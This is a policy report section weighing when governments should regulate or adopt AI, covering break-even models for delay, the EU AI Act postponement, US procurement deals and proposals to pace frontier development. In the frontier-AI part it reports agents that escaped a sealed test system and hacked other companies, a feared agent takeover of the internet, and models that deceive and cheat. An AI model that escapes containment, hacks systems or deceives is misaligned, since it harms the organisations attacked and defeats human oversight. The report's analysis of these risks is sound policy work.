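If a rule costs $10 million and has a 0.2 probability of proving necessary, the break-even loss from waiting a year is 10 × 0.8/0.2, or $40 million. If a year without a necessary rule would do $20 million of harm, waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × (10 + 20), or $6 million, compared with $10 million for acting now. If it would do $100 million of harm, waiting has an expected cost of $22 million, so the government should act now.

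Delay is the worse choice only if the harm is more than four times the cost of the rule, because in four cases out of five, waiting saves the government from paying for a useless rule.

The same formula supports acting early when the possible loss is catastrophic. Waiting is cheaper only when the probability p is below C/(C + L). If a year's delay could lead to a $10 billion disaster, a government should put off a $10 million rule only if the chance of needing it is below about one in a thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor would object, with some justification, that nobody has any basis for such a number. But a minister who decides to wait is still acting as if the probability were below the threshold.

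The model's most important omission is that waiting may reveal nothing. Let q be the chance that the year settles the question. Waiting saves the cost C only if the rule turns out to be unnecessary and the government finds this out, which has a probability of q(1 − p). The harm happens with probability p whether anyone learns anything or not. The break-even loss therefore becomes qC(1 − p)/p, which shrinks in proportion to q. For a rule that costs $10 million:

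| Probability that the rule is needed | Break-even loss if the year settles the question | If it has a 50% chance of doing so | If it has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $190 million | $95 million | $19 million |
| 20% | $40 million | $20 million | $4 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| 80% | $2.5 million | $1.25 million | $0.25 million |

If waiting a year is certain to produce no new evidence, the break-even loss is zero, so any expected harm from the delay makes waiting the worse choice. Being able to wait again next year doesn't change this, because the trade-off will be the same then.

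In the model, a government also can never recover the cost of an unnecessary rule. If it could get back half of the $10 million by repealing the rule a year later, the break-even loss in the original example would fall from $40 million to $20 million. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on the claim that early rules are hard to repeal, since a government that can easily repeal a rule can act first and correct its mistake later.

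If the evidence takes a year to arrive and legislators then need two more years to draft and pass a rule, waiting means three years of harm instead of one. The public suffers most of that harm, while companies pay most of the cost of regulating early, which may explain why companies so often find the evidence insufficient.

### Whether evidence arrives without rules

A government's decisions affect how much it learns while it waits. This is the main point of Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, who argue that demanding proof before making any rule may prevent anyone from gathering that proof.

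Developers have reasons not to share the evidence they hold. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions that led to it. Developers also have reasons not to create evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns firms against describing dangers in writing, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use the documents in court. If every developer follows that advice, a regulator could wait ten years for better evidence and still see very little of it.

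A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth in 1986. Nine successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty even if each launch had a 28% chance of disaster. Frontier models have a longer record, but each new generation can do things the last one couldn't, so the record of earlier models is only partial evidence that a new one is safe.

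Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, for example, while a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute for testing AI.

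The model supports this distinction. A reporting rule that costs $200,000 has a break-even loss of only $800,000 at a probability of 0.2, and it also makes it more likely that next year's decision about a costlier rule will rest on real information. Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the burden, which they call practically negligible for registration. Fifteen requirements add up, and the reports are useless if nobody in government has the time or skill to read them. But the companies concerned are few and rich, and several had already promised to do some of the same things voluntarily.

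Casper and colleagues mainly targeted *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, which held that any "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses. They found the article's proposals too vague to act on. They also complained that five of the 17 researchers had not disclosed ties to AI companies, and compared calls for more research with the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation. That comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it can't show that a particular request for evidence is wrong.

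The two sides have since moved closer. In 2025 the same 17 researchers and three more recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about safety, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. Most of these measures are on Casper's list in some form. The researchers, too, warned that industries have used appeals to evidence to justify inaction. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence should come before a restriction, such as a ban on releasing a certain kind of model.

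A government can wait passively, making no rule and doing nothing to find out whether it needs one, or it can wait actively. Active waiting means saying which question the delay should answer, giving someone the money and legal access to answer it, and setting a date for the decision. A government considering a testing law, for example, might require developers to report their results on dangerous capabilities for 18 months before it decides whether to make release depend on them. A benefits agency could run a three-month trial before signing a five-year contract. Both delays have drawbacks, but they make it more likely that useful evidence will be available when the decision is made.

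### The European Union's postponement

The European Union has postponed a major part of its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act puts special duties on high-risk systems, including systems that screen job applicants and AI built into products such as medical devices. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the deadline. It delayed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems in listed fields such as hiring, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. It did not delay the Act's separate rules for developers of general-purpose models.

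In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than it was worth. The European Commission had itself missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*, and several countries had not yet named an enforcement body. Even the EDPB and EDPS, two EU data protection bodies that were worried about the delay, granted that some of the reasons might be "at least partially objective".

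The EU was waiting for its own standards and regulators to be ready, not for evidence of harm. More time may well produce both, but it will do less to fix faults in the law's design. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks that the Act overregulates, describes these faults in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). The same standards are supposed to cover healthcare, policing and education, and a standard that suits one field may mean almost nothing in another. Few organisations are qualified to carry out the required assessments. A company that couldn't comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it in late 2027. Raposo adds that prolonged uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time, so a delay can help incumbents just as an early rule can.

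Critics who want stronger regulation object to the harm that the delay allows. The duties generally do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design changes significantly. Under the new law, selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch their riskiest products early. In the simple model, the extra harm stops once the rule takes effect, but here some of it could continue as long as the old systems are in use.

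The duties have a different deadline for systems used by public authorities, to which they will apply by 2 August 2030, according to *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations. A benefits agency that signed a five-year contract in January 2027 could run a high-risk system for more than three and a half years before the duties applied. They would apply sooner if the supplier made a major redesign. This protects claimants from untested changes but may also discourage the supplier from improving the system.

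EDRi also complains that the Commission published no robust assessment of the delay's effects. If so, lawmakers had companies' estimates of the cost of compliance but no official figure for the harm that a further 16 months of delay might do. The final law also drops the requirement for suppliers to give their reasons in the public register when they decide that a system in a high-risk field is not itself high-risk, though they must still register the system.

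In January 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked lawmakers to consider a narrower postponement, which would keep the original dates for some duties, such as transparency, while companies waited for the standards they needed to meet the rest.

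## The case for adopting AI in government quickly

Waiting to buy AI, like waiting to regulate it, can do good or harm. A benefits agency that spends a year studying an AI agent will avoid a bad purchase if the agent proves poor, but if it proves good, claimants will have waited an extra year for better service. Advocates of rapid adoption think officials give far too little thought to those claimants.

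### What delay costs

Suppose the agency receives 10,000 claims a month, and the agent would cut the average wait by three weeks. If the agency delayed adoption by a year, claimants would wait a combined 360,000 extra weeks, during which some would borrow money or fall behind on rent. If the agent also saved caseworkers ten minutes a claim, the delay would use up 20,000 hours of their time, about as much as twelve full-time employees work in a year.

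None of this shows up in an audit. An official may have to explain to legislators why they approved a tool that wrongly refused 200 people, but will probably never hear about it if they hold up a useful one. This imbalance is the best reason for someone outside the agency to push it to move faster. But the argument depends on the three-week figure, which is a guess until somebody runs a proper trial.

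Staff may use AI even if their agency refuses to buy it. *OneGov AI deals are ending*, an August 2026 article on the federal technology news site FedScoop, cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools their organisation had not approved. An agency has no logs of that use and no contract protecting the data. This is a good reason to give staff an approved chatbot soon, but a much weaker reason to let an AI agent sort claims.

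Supporters of fast adoption also argue that officials learn to govern AI by using it. This is partly true. The benefits agency can't write a good set of test claims until its caseworkers have seen what kinds of mistakes the agent makes, and an official who has watched an agent misread a document will ask a supplier better questions. But what officials learn depends on what they use AI for. Drafting emails with a chatbot teaches a regulator almost nothing about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Officials also need to record the errors they see, which people in a hurry tend not to do.

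### The argument from competition

The military case is simpler. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in a Department of War release (the Pentagon's new name for itself) that there is "no prize for second place" in AI. Rival armed forces can use many of the same commercial models, so the advantage may go to whichever adopts them first.

The growth rates from earlier in the report show how far behind a slow approval process could leave the government. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a year-old model can handle tasks less than a third as long as the newest model can. If it doubles every three months, the fraction is one sixteenth. Those figures are for software tasks and may not apply to logistics or intelligence. Hurried deployment also carries military risks, because an enemy can exploit a flaw that nobody had time to find.

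Economic competition gives governments another reason to buy AI. The US government wants its agencies to use as much American-made AI as the law allows, which brings American developers revenue and experience. This may be sensible industrial policy, but it is irrelevant to whether a particular product will serve claimants well.

### The American memoranda

On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI. One of them, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), gave every agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer. Larger agencies had 180 days, until 30 September 2025, to produce a strategy for removing barriers to AI use. Agencies had another six months, 365 days in all, to document their safeguards for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal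 basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

The safeguards are substantial on paper. An AI agent that drafts benefit decisions would probably count as high-impact even if a caseworker signed each one. The agency would have to test the agent before use, compare its expected benefit with the existing process, and stop using it if the agent did not comply. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the memoranda as largely continuing earlier policy.

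Agencies can avoid the safeguards in two ways. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt, although agencies should still apply the safeguards where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations. That officer's job is to promote AI in the agency, but OMB requires agencies to report each waiver to it within 30 days and publish a summary, so outsiders can at least see how often officers use the power.

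OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) covers purchasing and is more cautious. It warns agencies that depending on a single vendor can be costly, and advises them to check for this risk and test products in conditions close to real use before they buy. The memorandum applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to renewals after that date. Both memoranda were still federal policy in September 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing body, cited them in support of a new deal.

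### AI for a dollar

GSA has probably done more than OMB to speed up adoption, because it made AI almost free. In August 2025, under a programme called OneGov, it arranged for a whole agency to get ChatGPT or Claude for $1 a year (Washington Technology, *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2025). Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini. Ask Sage, a company that helps organisations use AI products, filed protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals, claiming among other things that the deals got around competition rules. The deals went ahead, and by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through OneGov.

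The cheap offers were due to end in September 2026. GSA has since replaced two of them and extended the third:

| Product | Price from August 2025 | Terms in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | $1 per agency per year | 50% discount on use for 27 months from 1 October 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude | $1 per agency per year | 40% discount on use |
| Google's Gemini | $0.47 per agency per year | Same price until 28 February 2027 |

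Google has now extended its Gemini deal twice, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). The new OpenAI and Anthropic agreements have no minimum purchase. Agencies pay for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so an agency that stops using the product stops paying. That is an improvement on a fixed subscription, but the bill is hard to predict, as the research firm Gartner warns in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). If 500 of an agency's 10,000 employees each use a hundred times as many tokens as a typical colleague, they will account for 84% of the cost, and the agency may not know who they are until it receives the first invoice.

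GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion, or $400 per employee, and given roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. Its announcement does not explain how it calculated the savings. If GSA measured the discount from the normal price, it counted money that many agencies would never have spent. Such a discount also does not measure whether the tools made anyone's work faster or better.

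### The Pentagon's 30 days

In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff a version of Google's Gemini. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that Hegseth's memo describes it as a secure service for tasks such as research and writing documents, and authorises it for sensitive but unclassified information. Google said more than 3 million people would have access.

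Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 went further. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary for defence contractors, describes a directive to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the Pentagon can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. Officials must also report monthly on how quickly the strategy's main projects are deploying AI. The Pentagon's Department of War page lists seven such "pace-setting" projects, including AI-powered swarms, battle management agents and GenAI.mil.

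The 30-day target gives AI companies partial control over the timetable, because the 30 days start when a company releases a model. A month may be enough to check a small update to a writing assistant, but it is very little time to find out how a new model behaves when it helps to plan an operation. A tester who needs three months will delay a project whose speed senior officials review every month.

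### Britain's plan and its agreements

In January 2025 the British government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and promised to take forward all 50 of its recommendations. A year later ministers counted 38 of the 50 actions as complete. That count measures whether departments did what they promised, but not whether services improved as a result.

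For public services, Clifford proposed that departments look for promising uses, test them quickly and expand the ones that work, a method called "Scan, Pilot, Scale" in the plan. Small pilots would get money easily, with more controls as spending grew, so a £20,000 experiment would not need the paperwork of a £20 million contract. But cost is a poor guide to harm, because a very cheap pilot could still deny benefits to people who are entitled to them.

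Britain also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Neither is legally binding or commits the government to buying anything. In a separate July 2025 agreement, Google Cloud offered to help train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030. These agreements affect the pace of adoption less directly than a one-dollar price does, but a company that has helped a department work out what it needs will be well placed when the department decides to buy.

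### How buying can replace judgement

A government can end up depending on an AI product through a series of steps that each look reasonable, without anyone having decided that it was the best one. Xavier warns about this uncritical acceleration.

Suppose a supplier offers a benefits agency its AI agent for $1 for the first year. The purchase needs no new budget, so nobody has to write down what the agent should achieve or measure how long claims take to process without it. Then the minister announces that 80% of caseworkers will be using AI by December. Managers can meet that target by handing out accounts, whether or not the agent helps.

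The agency next runs a pilot in a few offices, where the average time to process a claim falls from 20 days to 16. The managers report a saving of four days. But the number of claims always drops after the winter, and in offices without the agent the average also falls, from 20 days to 17. Compared with those offices, the agent probably saves one day, a quarter of what the managers reported. If the pilot offices volunteered, even that day may be due to keener staff.

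By the time the contract is up for renewal, caseworkers have built their routines around the AI agent. Suppose the agency has 10,000 employees and a rival product costs $150 per person a year. If switching takes each employee five hours at $50 an hour, it costs $250 per person, or $2.5 million in total. Over a two-year contract, the current supplier can charge up to $125 more per person each year than its rival before switching would save the agency money. If the two products were equally good, an agency choosing between them for the first time would buy the cheaper one.

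Agencies may be legally and technically free to leave a tool, but most people stay because switching is a nuisance. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, calls this behavioural lock-in. FedScoop reported that she also argues agencies lose their bargaining power once the low introductory prices end, so they should agree on later prices and prepare to leave before they become dependent. ProPublica compares the AI deals to Microsoft's earlier offer of a "free" security upgrade to government customers, which it treats as a cautionary tale.

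The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has followed part of this path. It gave its workforce access to Claude in December 2025, after Anthropic's $1 offer. On 19 October 2026, twelve days before that discount was due to end, it announced plans to give Anthropic an interim award without open competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) quotes the department describing the requirement as "continuity of the existing Claude deployment". The department also argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summarising. Tillipman pointed out that these are fairly general chatbot services and read the notice as an admission of dependence.

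That seems right about the stated justification. That doesn't mean Claude was a bad choice, since HHS staff may have found it very useful. But "we already use it" would justify renewing a poor product just as well as a good one.

### The forecast inside a fast purchase

An agency can adopt an AI tool quickly without forecasting AI progress when the tool is already worth its price. If a chatbot saves staff enough time today to justify what it costs, the agency doesn't need a view about AI in 2030.

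An agency that buys an unreliable AI product is betting that the product will improve. Suppose an AI agent handles 200,000 claims a year for a fee of $2 million. Each claim it handles saves $20 of staff time, but each serious error costs $500 to correct. If it makes serious errors in 3% of claims, the agency saves $4 million on staff time and spends $3 million on corrections, so after the fee it loses $1 million a year. If the error rate fell to 1%, the agency would gain $1 million a year.

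Over a five-year contract, the purchase breaks even only if that improvement arrives within two and a half years. If it arrives after one year, the agency gains $3 million. If it never arrives, the agency loses $5 million, a figure that excludes the harm to people whose claims were mishandled. The purchase therefore makes financial sense only with a forecast that the improvement will arrive in time, even if the manager who signs the contract never mentions one.

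Rapid progress is also a weaker argument for a long contract than it seems. If models are improving quickly, next year's product will probably be better or cheaper, so a buyer should want to be free to switch.

### What defenders of speed reply

Defenders of speed point out that slow procurement wastes money too. In 2005 the FBI gave up on Virtual Case File, a custom-built system for managing investigations, after spending about $170 million. The FBI's director told Congress that companies were by then selling suitable products that had not existed when the project began. A government that takes four years to specify and buy an AI system could easily repeat that mistake, because the system would be designed around obsolete models. In a White House (2025) statement, Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, blamed a widening gap in government AI adoption largely on bureaucracy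 and outdated purchasing.

In this view, the OneGov offers were a cheap way to avoid that kind of waste. Laura Stanton, then acting commissioner of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try new technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. Barbaccia expected the trial period to also help with prices, because suppliers could base renewal offers on records of actual use. GSA also argues that agencies lose bargaining power when they buy separately and regain it through a single deal.

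Short contracts are the best part of this reply. In the example above, an agency with a one-year contract could leave after losing $1 million, instead of losing $5 million over five years. The token-based deals commit agencies to no spending at all. GSA has also added a clause to new contracts, effective 19 October 2026, that lets the government suspend its use of a language model at any time and requires suppliers to report within seven days any change that materially weakens safeguards or performance, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

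There is some evidence that agencies can switch AI providers. The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini in 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. But it took a presidential order to start the move, and replacing the model behind one chatbot is easier than changing a whole department's habits.

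The right to leave is also of little use unless the agency keeps enough caseworkers to do the job by hand, and their salaries reduce the savings that made the AI agent attractive.

HHS says it will eventually hold a competition for AI services and make awards to several suppliers. The $1 offer will look like the cheap trial that GSA describes if Claude's rivals win a good share of the department's work, but Tillipman's account will look more accurate if HHS keeps extending the interim award.

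## The case for acting now on the forecast of rapid progress

People who want governments to act now on the forecast of rapid progress believe that some mistakes with frontier AI can't be corrected afterwards. They would plan above all for the possibility that AI will soon do most AI research, even if other futures are plausible. Their case concerns regulators' rules for developers. It has little bearing on what an agency buys, because an agency that buys a poor AI agent can cancel the contract and go back to sorting claims by hand.

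### Why rules might come too late

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement. No AI system can yet build its successor without human help, but Amodei thinks one may soon be able to.

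Such a loop would shorten the time between models while governments kept working at their usual speed. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Suppose a company needs six months to produce a new model, and each model cuts the time needed for the next one by a third. The next three would take 4, 2.7 and 1.8 months. If a government began work on an emergency rule when the first model appeared and finished nine months later, the company would already have built all three. At a steady six months per model, it would have built one. Real progress would probably be less smooth, because even AI systems doing research need chips to run experiments.

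Companies also use new models in their own research before selling them. A law that only required tests before release would not apply during that period, which is when a self-improving system would be most dangerous.

Amodei's other reason for alarm is an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. Its agents had escaped a sealed test system, got onto the internet and broken into the systems of two or more other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. That is sooner than most legislatures could respond to a first attack. He said only that agents "could" do this by then,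 so he would not be proved wrong if it didn't happen.

### The argument from unequal costs

A government that slows AI development for a year can lift the rule if the danger proves imaginary, and the world gets the benefits of AI a year late. But if it doesn't slow development and people lose control of a powerful system, it may never get a chance to correct the mistake. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is.

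The argument can work even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose a one-year slowdown costs the world one year of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 50 years of them. The slowdown is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 50, or two percentage points. More generally, a delay of d years is worthwhile when

r × N > d,

where r is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe and N is the size of the catastrophe, measured in years of lost benefits. A fall in risk from 30% to 27% would justify the one-year delay, and so would a fall from 4% to 1%.

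The formula also shows how the argument can go wrong. If N is 10,000, a one-year delay needs to reduce the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point to be worthwhile, and nobody could measure so small a change. RAND's researchers warned about this overreach. The risk reduction, r, can also be negative. If careful developers slow down and a careless one builds the dangerous system first, the delay has made catastrophe more likely, and a larger N makes that worse.

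The value of extra time depends on what people would do with it. Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

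### "Pacing the Frontier"

The mildest proposal is a one-sentence open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026). The letter had 1,324 signatures by the start of August (Willison, 2026), and the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

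The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similarly conditional terms, saying that AI might "at some point in the future" speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it. The signers want the government's help because of what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but any that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. An agreement would solve this only if each company could check that the others were keeping to it, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments must lay this groundwork in advance, or they will have to use much worse methods later.

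This is close to what Winter and Bullock call radical optionality. Someone who thinks rapid progress is unlikely could support it, since the main downside is spending money and effort on tools that may go unused.

### Amodei's speed limit

By November Amodei wanted a law. On 29 September the leading labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but eleven weeks after his September essay there were still no new laws, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. His outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) has five parts:

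- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
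- Companies would wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- The government would control the overall pace of progress.

Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he prefers blocking because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. But someone would have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment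 is so immature. He still wants the government to have the power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, compared with the recommended 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure. The company also postponed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called this delay "very substantial in a race" where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a leading company will accept only two weeks on its own, a longer wait probably requires a law that also binds its rivals.

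Even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by less than Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the best AI system already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. At the rate for the 60-day wait, a full year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months. It would probably require more, since the 14-day wait produced more delay per day than the 60-day one did.

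Lifland's estimates are similar but come from the same group's model, so they are not independent support. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. All these figures are very uncertain. The outline also includes the power to block models, which could delay progress much longer.

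### A pause and a ban

Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. Lifland disagrees, and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed, American companies would resume work, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Lifland expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, so a few months would not help much. Häggström also advises stopping AI development rather than slowing it down.

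Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. In September 2026, they introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. According to their summary, the bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had rules and a way to review models. A person who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the United States would seek agreements to stop other countries from building it.

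Several employees of AI companies endorsed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that on the current path the most likely outcome was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker measures.

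The bill's definition of superintelligence is a serious problem because, read literally, it may cover products that companies already sell. It includes any AI that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The first court case under a ban meant to prevent a future danger could therefore be about existing chatbots.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a company finishes training a model that can do most of its researchers' work. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" would want the government to have a tested way to slow every company down, but their proposal would not automatically trigger a slowdown. Amodei's law would stop the company from using the model to improve later ones until about the end of April, or the end of May if the wait were 90 days. If Lifland's pause were in force, the company would already have stopped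 the research that led to the model. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the company could not have developed the model until the new department had its rules in place, and if the model counted as superintelligence, the department would have it destroyed.

The proposals also differ in how much they would hold back AI development if the forecast were wrong. If progress slowed, few models would be much more capable than the one before, so Amodei's waiting period would rarely apply. A general pause would stop development immediately, whether or not the danger was real.

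### What critics say

Caution is less reversible than proponents of the argument from unequal costs suggest. If a rule delays a cure that AI would have helped find, lifting the rule a year later won't bring back the people who died of the disease that year. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

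The formula already counts those losses as part of a lost year of benefits, but only if the pause ends after 12 months. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would last until a new department was ready. If that took three years, the pause would need to reduce the risk by more than six percentage points in the earlier example, instead of two. Supporters can reply that people would keep the benefits of existing AI during a pause on stronger systems, so they would lose less.

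Some critics also distrust the companies' motives. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of the rules, while businesses with many small custom models cannot. One answer, given by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, is that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. VandeHei and Allen answer that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. These answers conflict, because exempting small models would leave that danger unaddressed, while covering them would support Sacks's objection about cost.

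Amodei has rejected some terms that a self-interested company would want. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts the need for regulation but objects to letting Anthropic design it while the company is winning the race. Supporters of the ban said much the same at its launch, including that "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, 2026). This objection is a good reason for legislators to get independent advice on every clause, but it doesn't show that a waiting period is a bad idea.

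The hardest objection to answer is that China may not slow down. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If a waiting period delayed American superintelligence by four months and China kept going, it would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is plausible for a four-month delay, but the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for is longer than the whole lead, so it would require either Chinese cooperation or export controls that widen the gap. The White House has taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which is useful but far short of an agreement to slow down.

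### False alarms and broad timelines

People who warn of imminent danger may also lose the public's trust if nothing happens. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay about planning for AI, expects some loss of trust in 2027, because many people heard of a scenario called *AI 2027* and took it for a precise prediction.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote that scenario, is well known for expecting powerful AI soon. He thinks 2028 is the single most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, but he puts the chance that it will do so by then at only 27%. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. A minister who told the public that such AI was coming by 2028 would probably be wrong, even if Kokotajlo's forecast was a good one.

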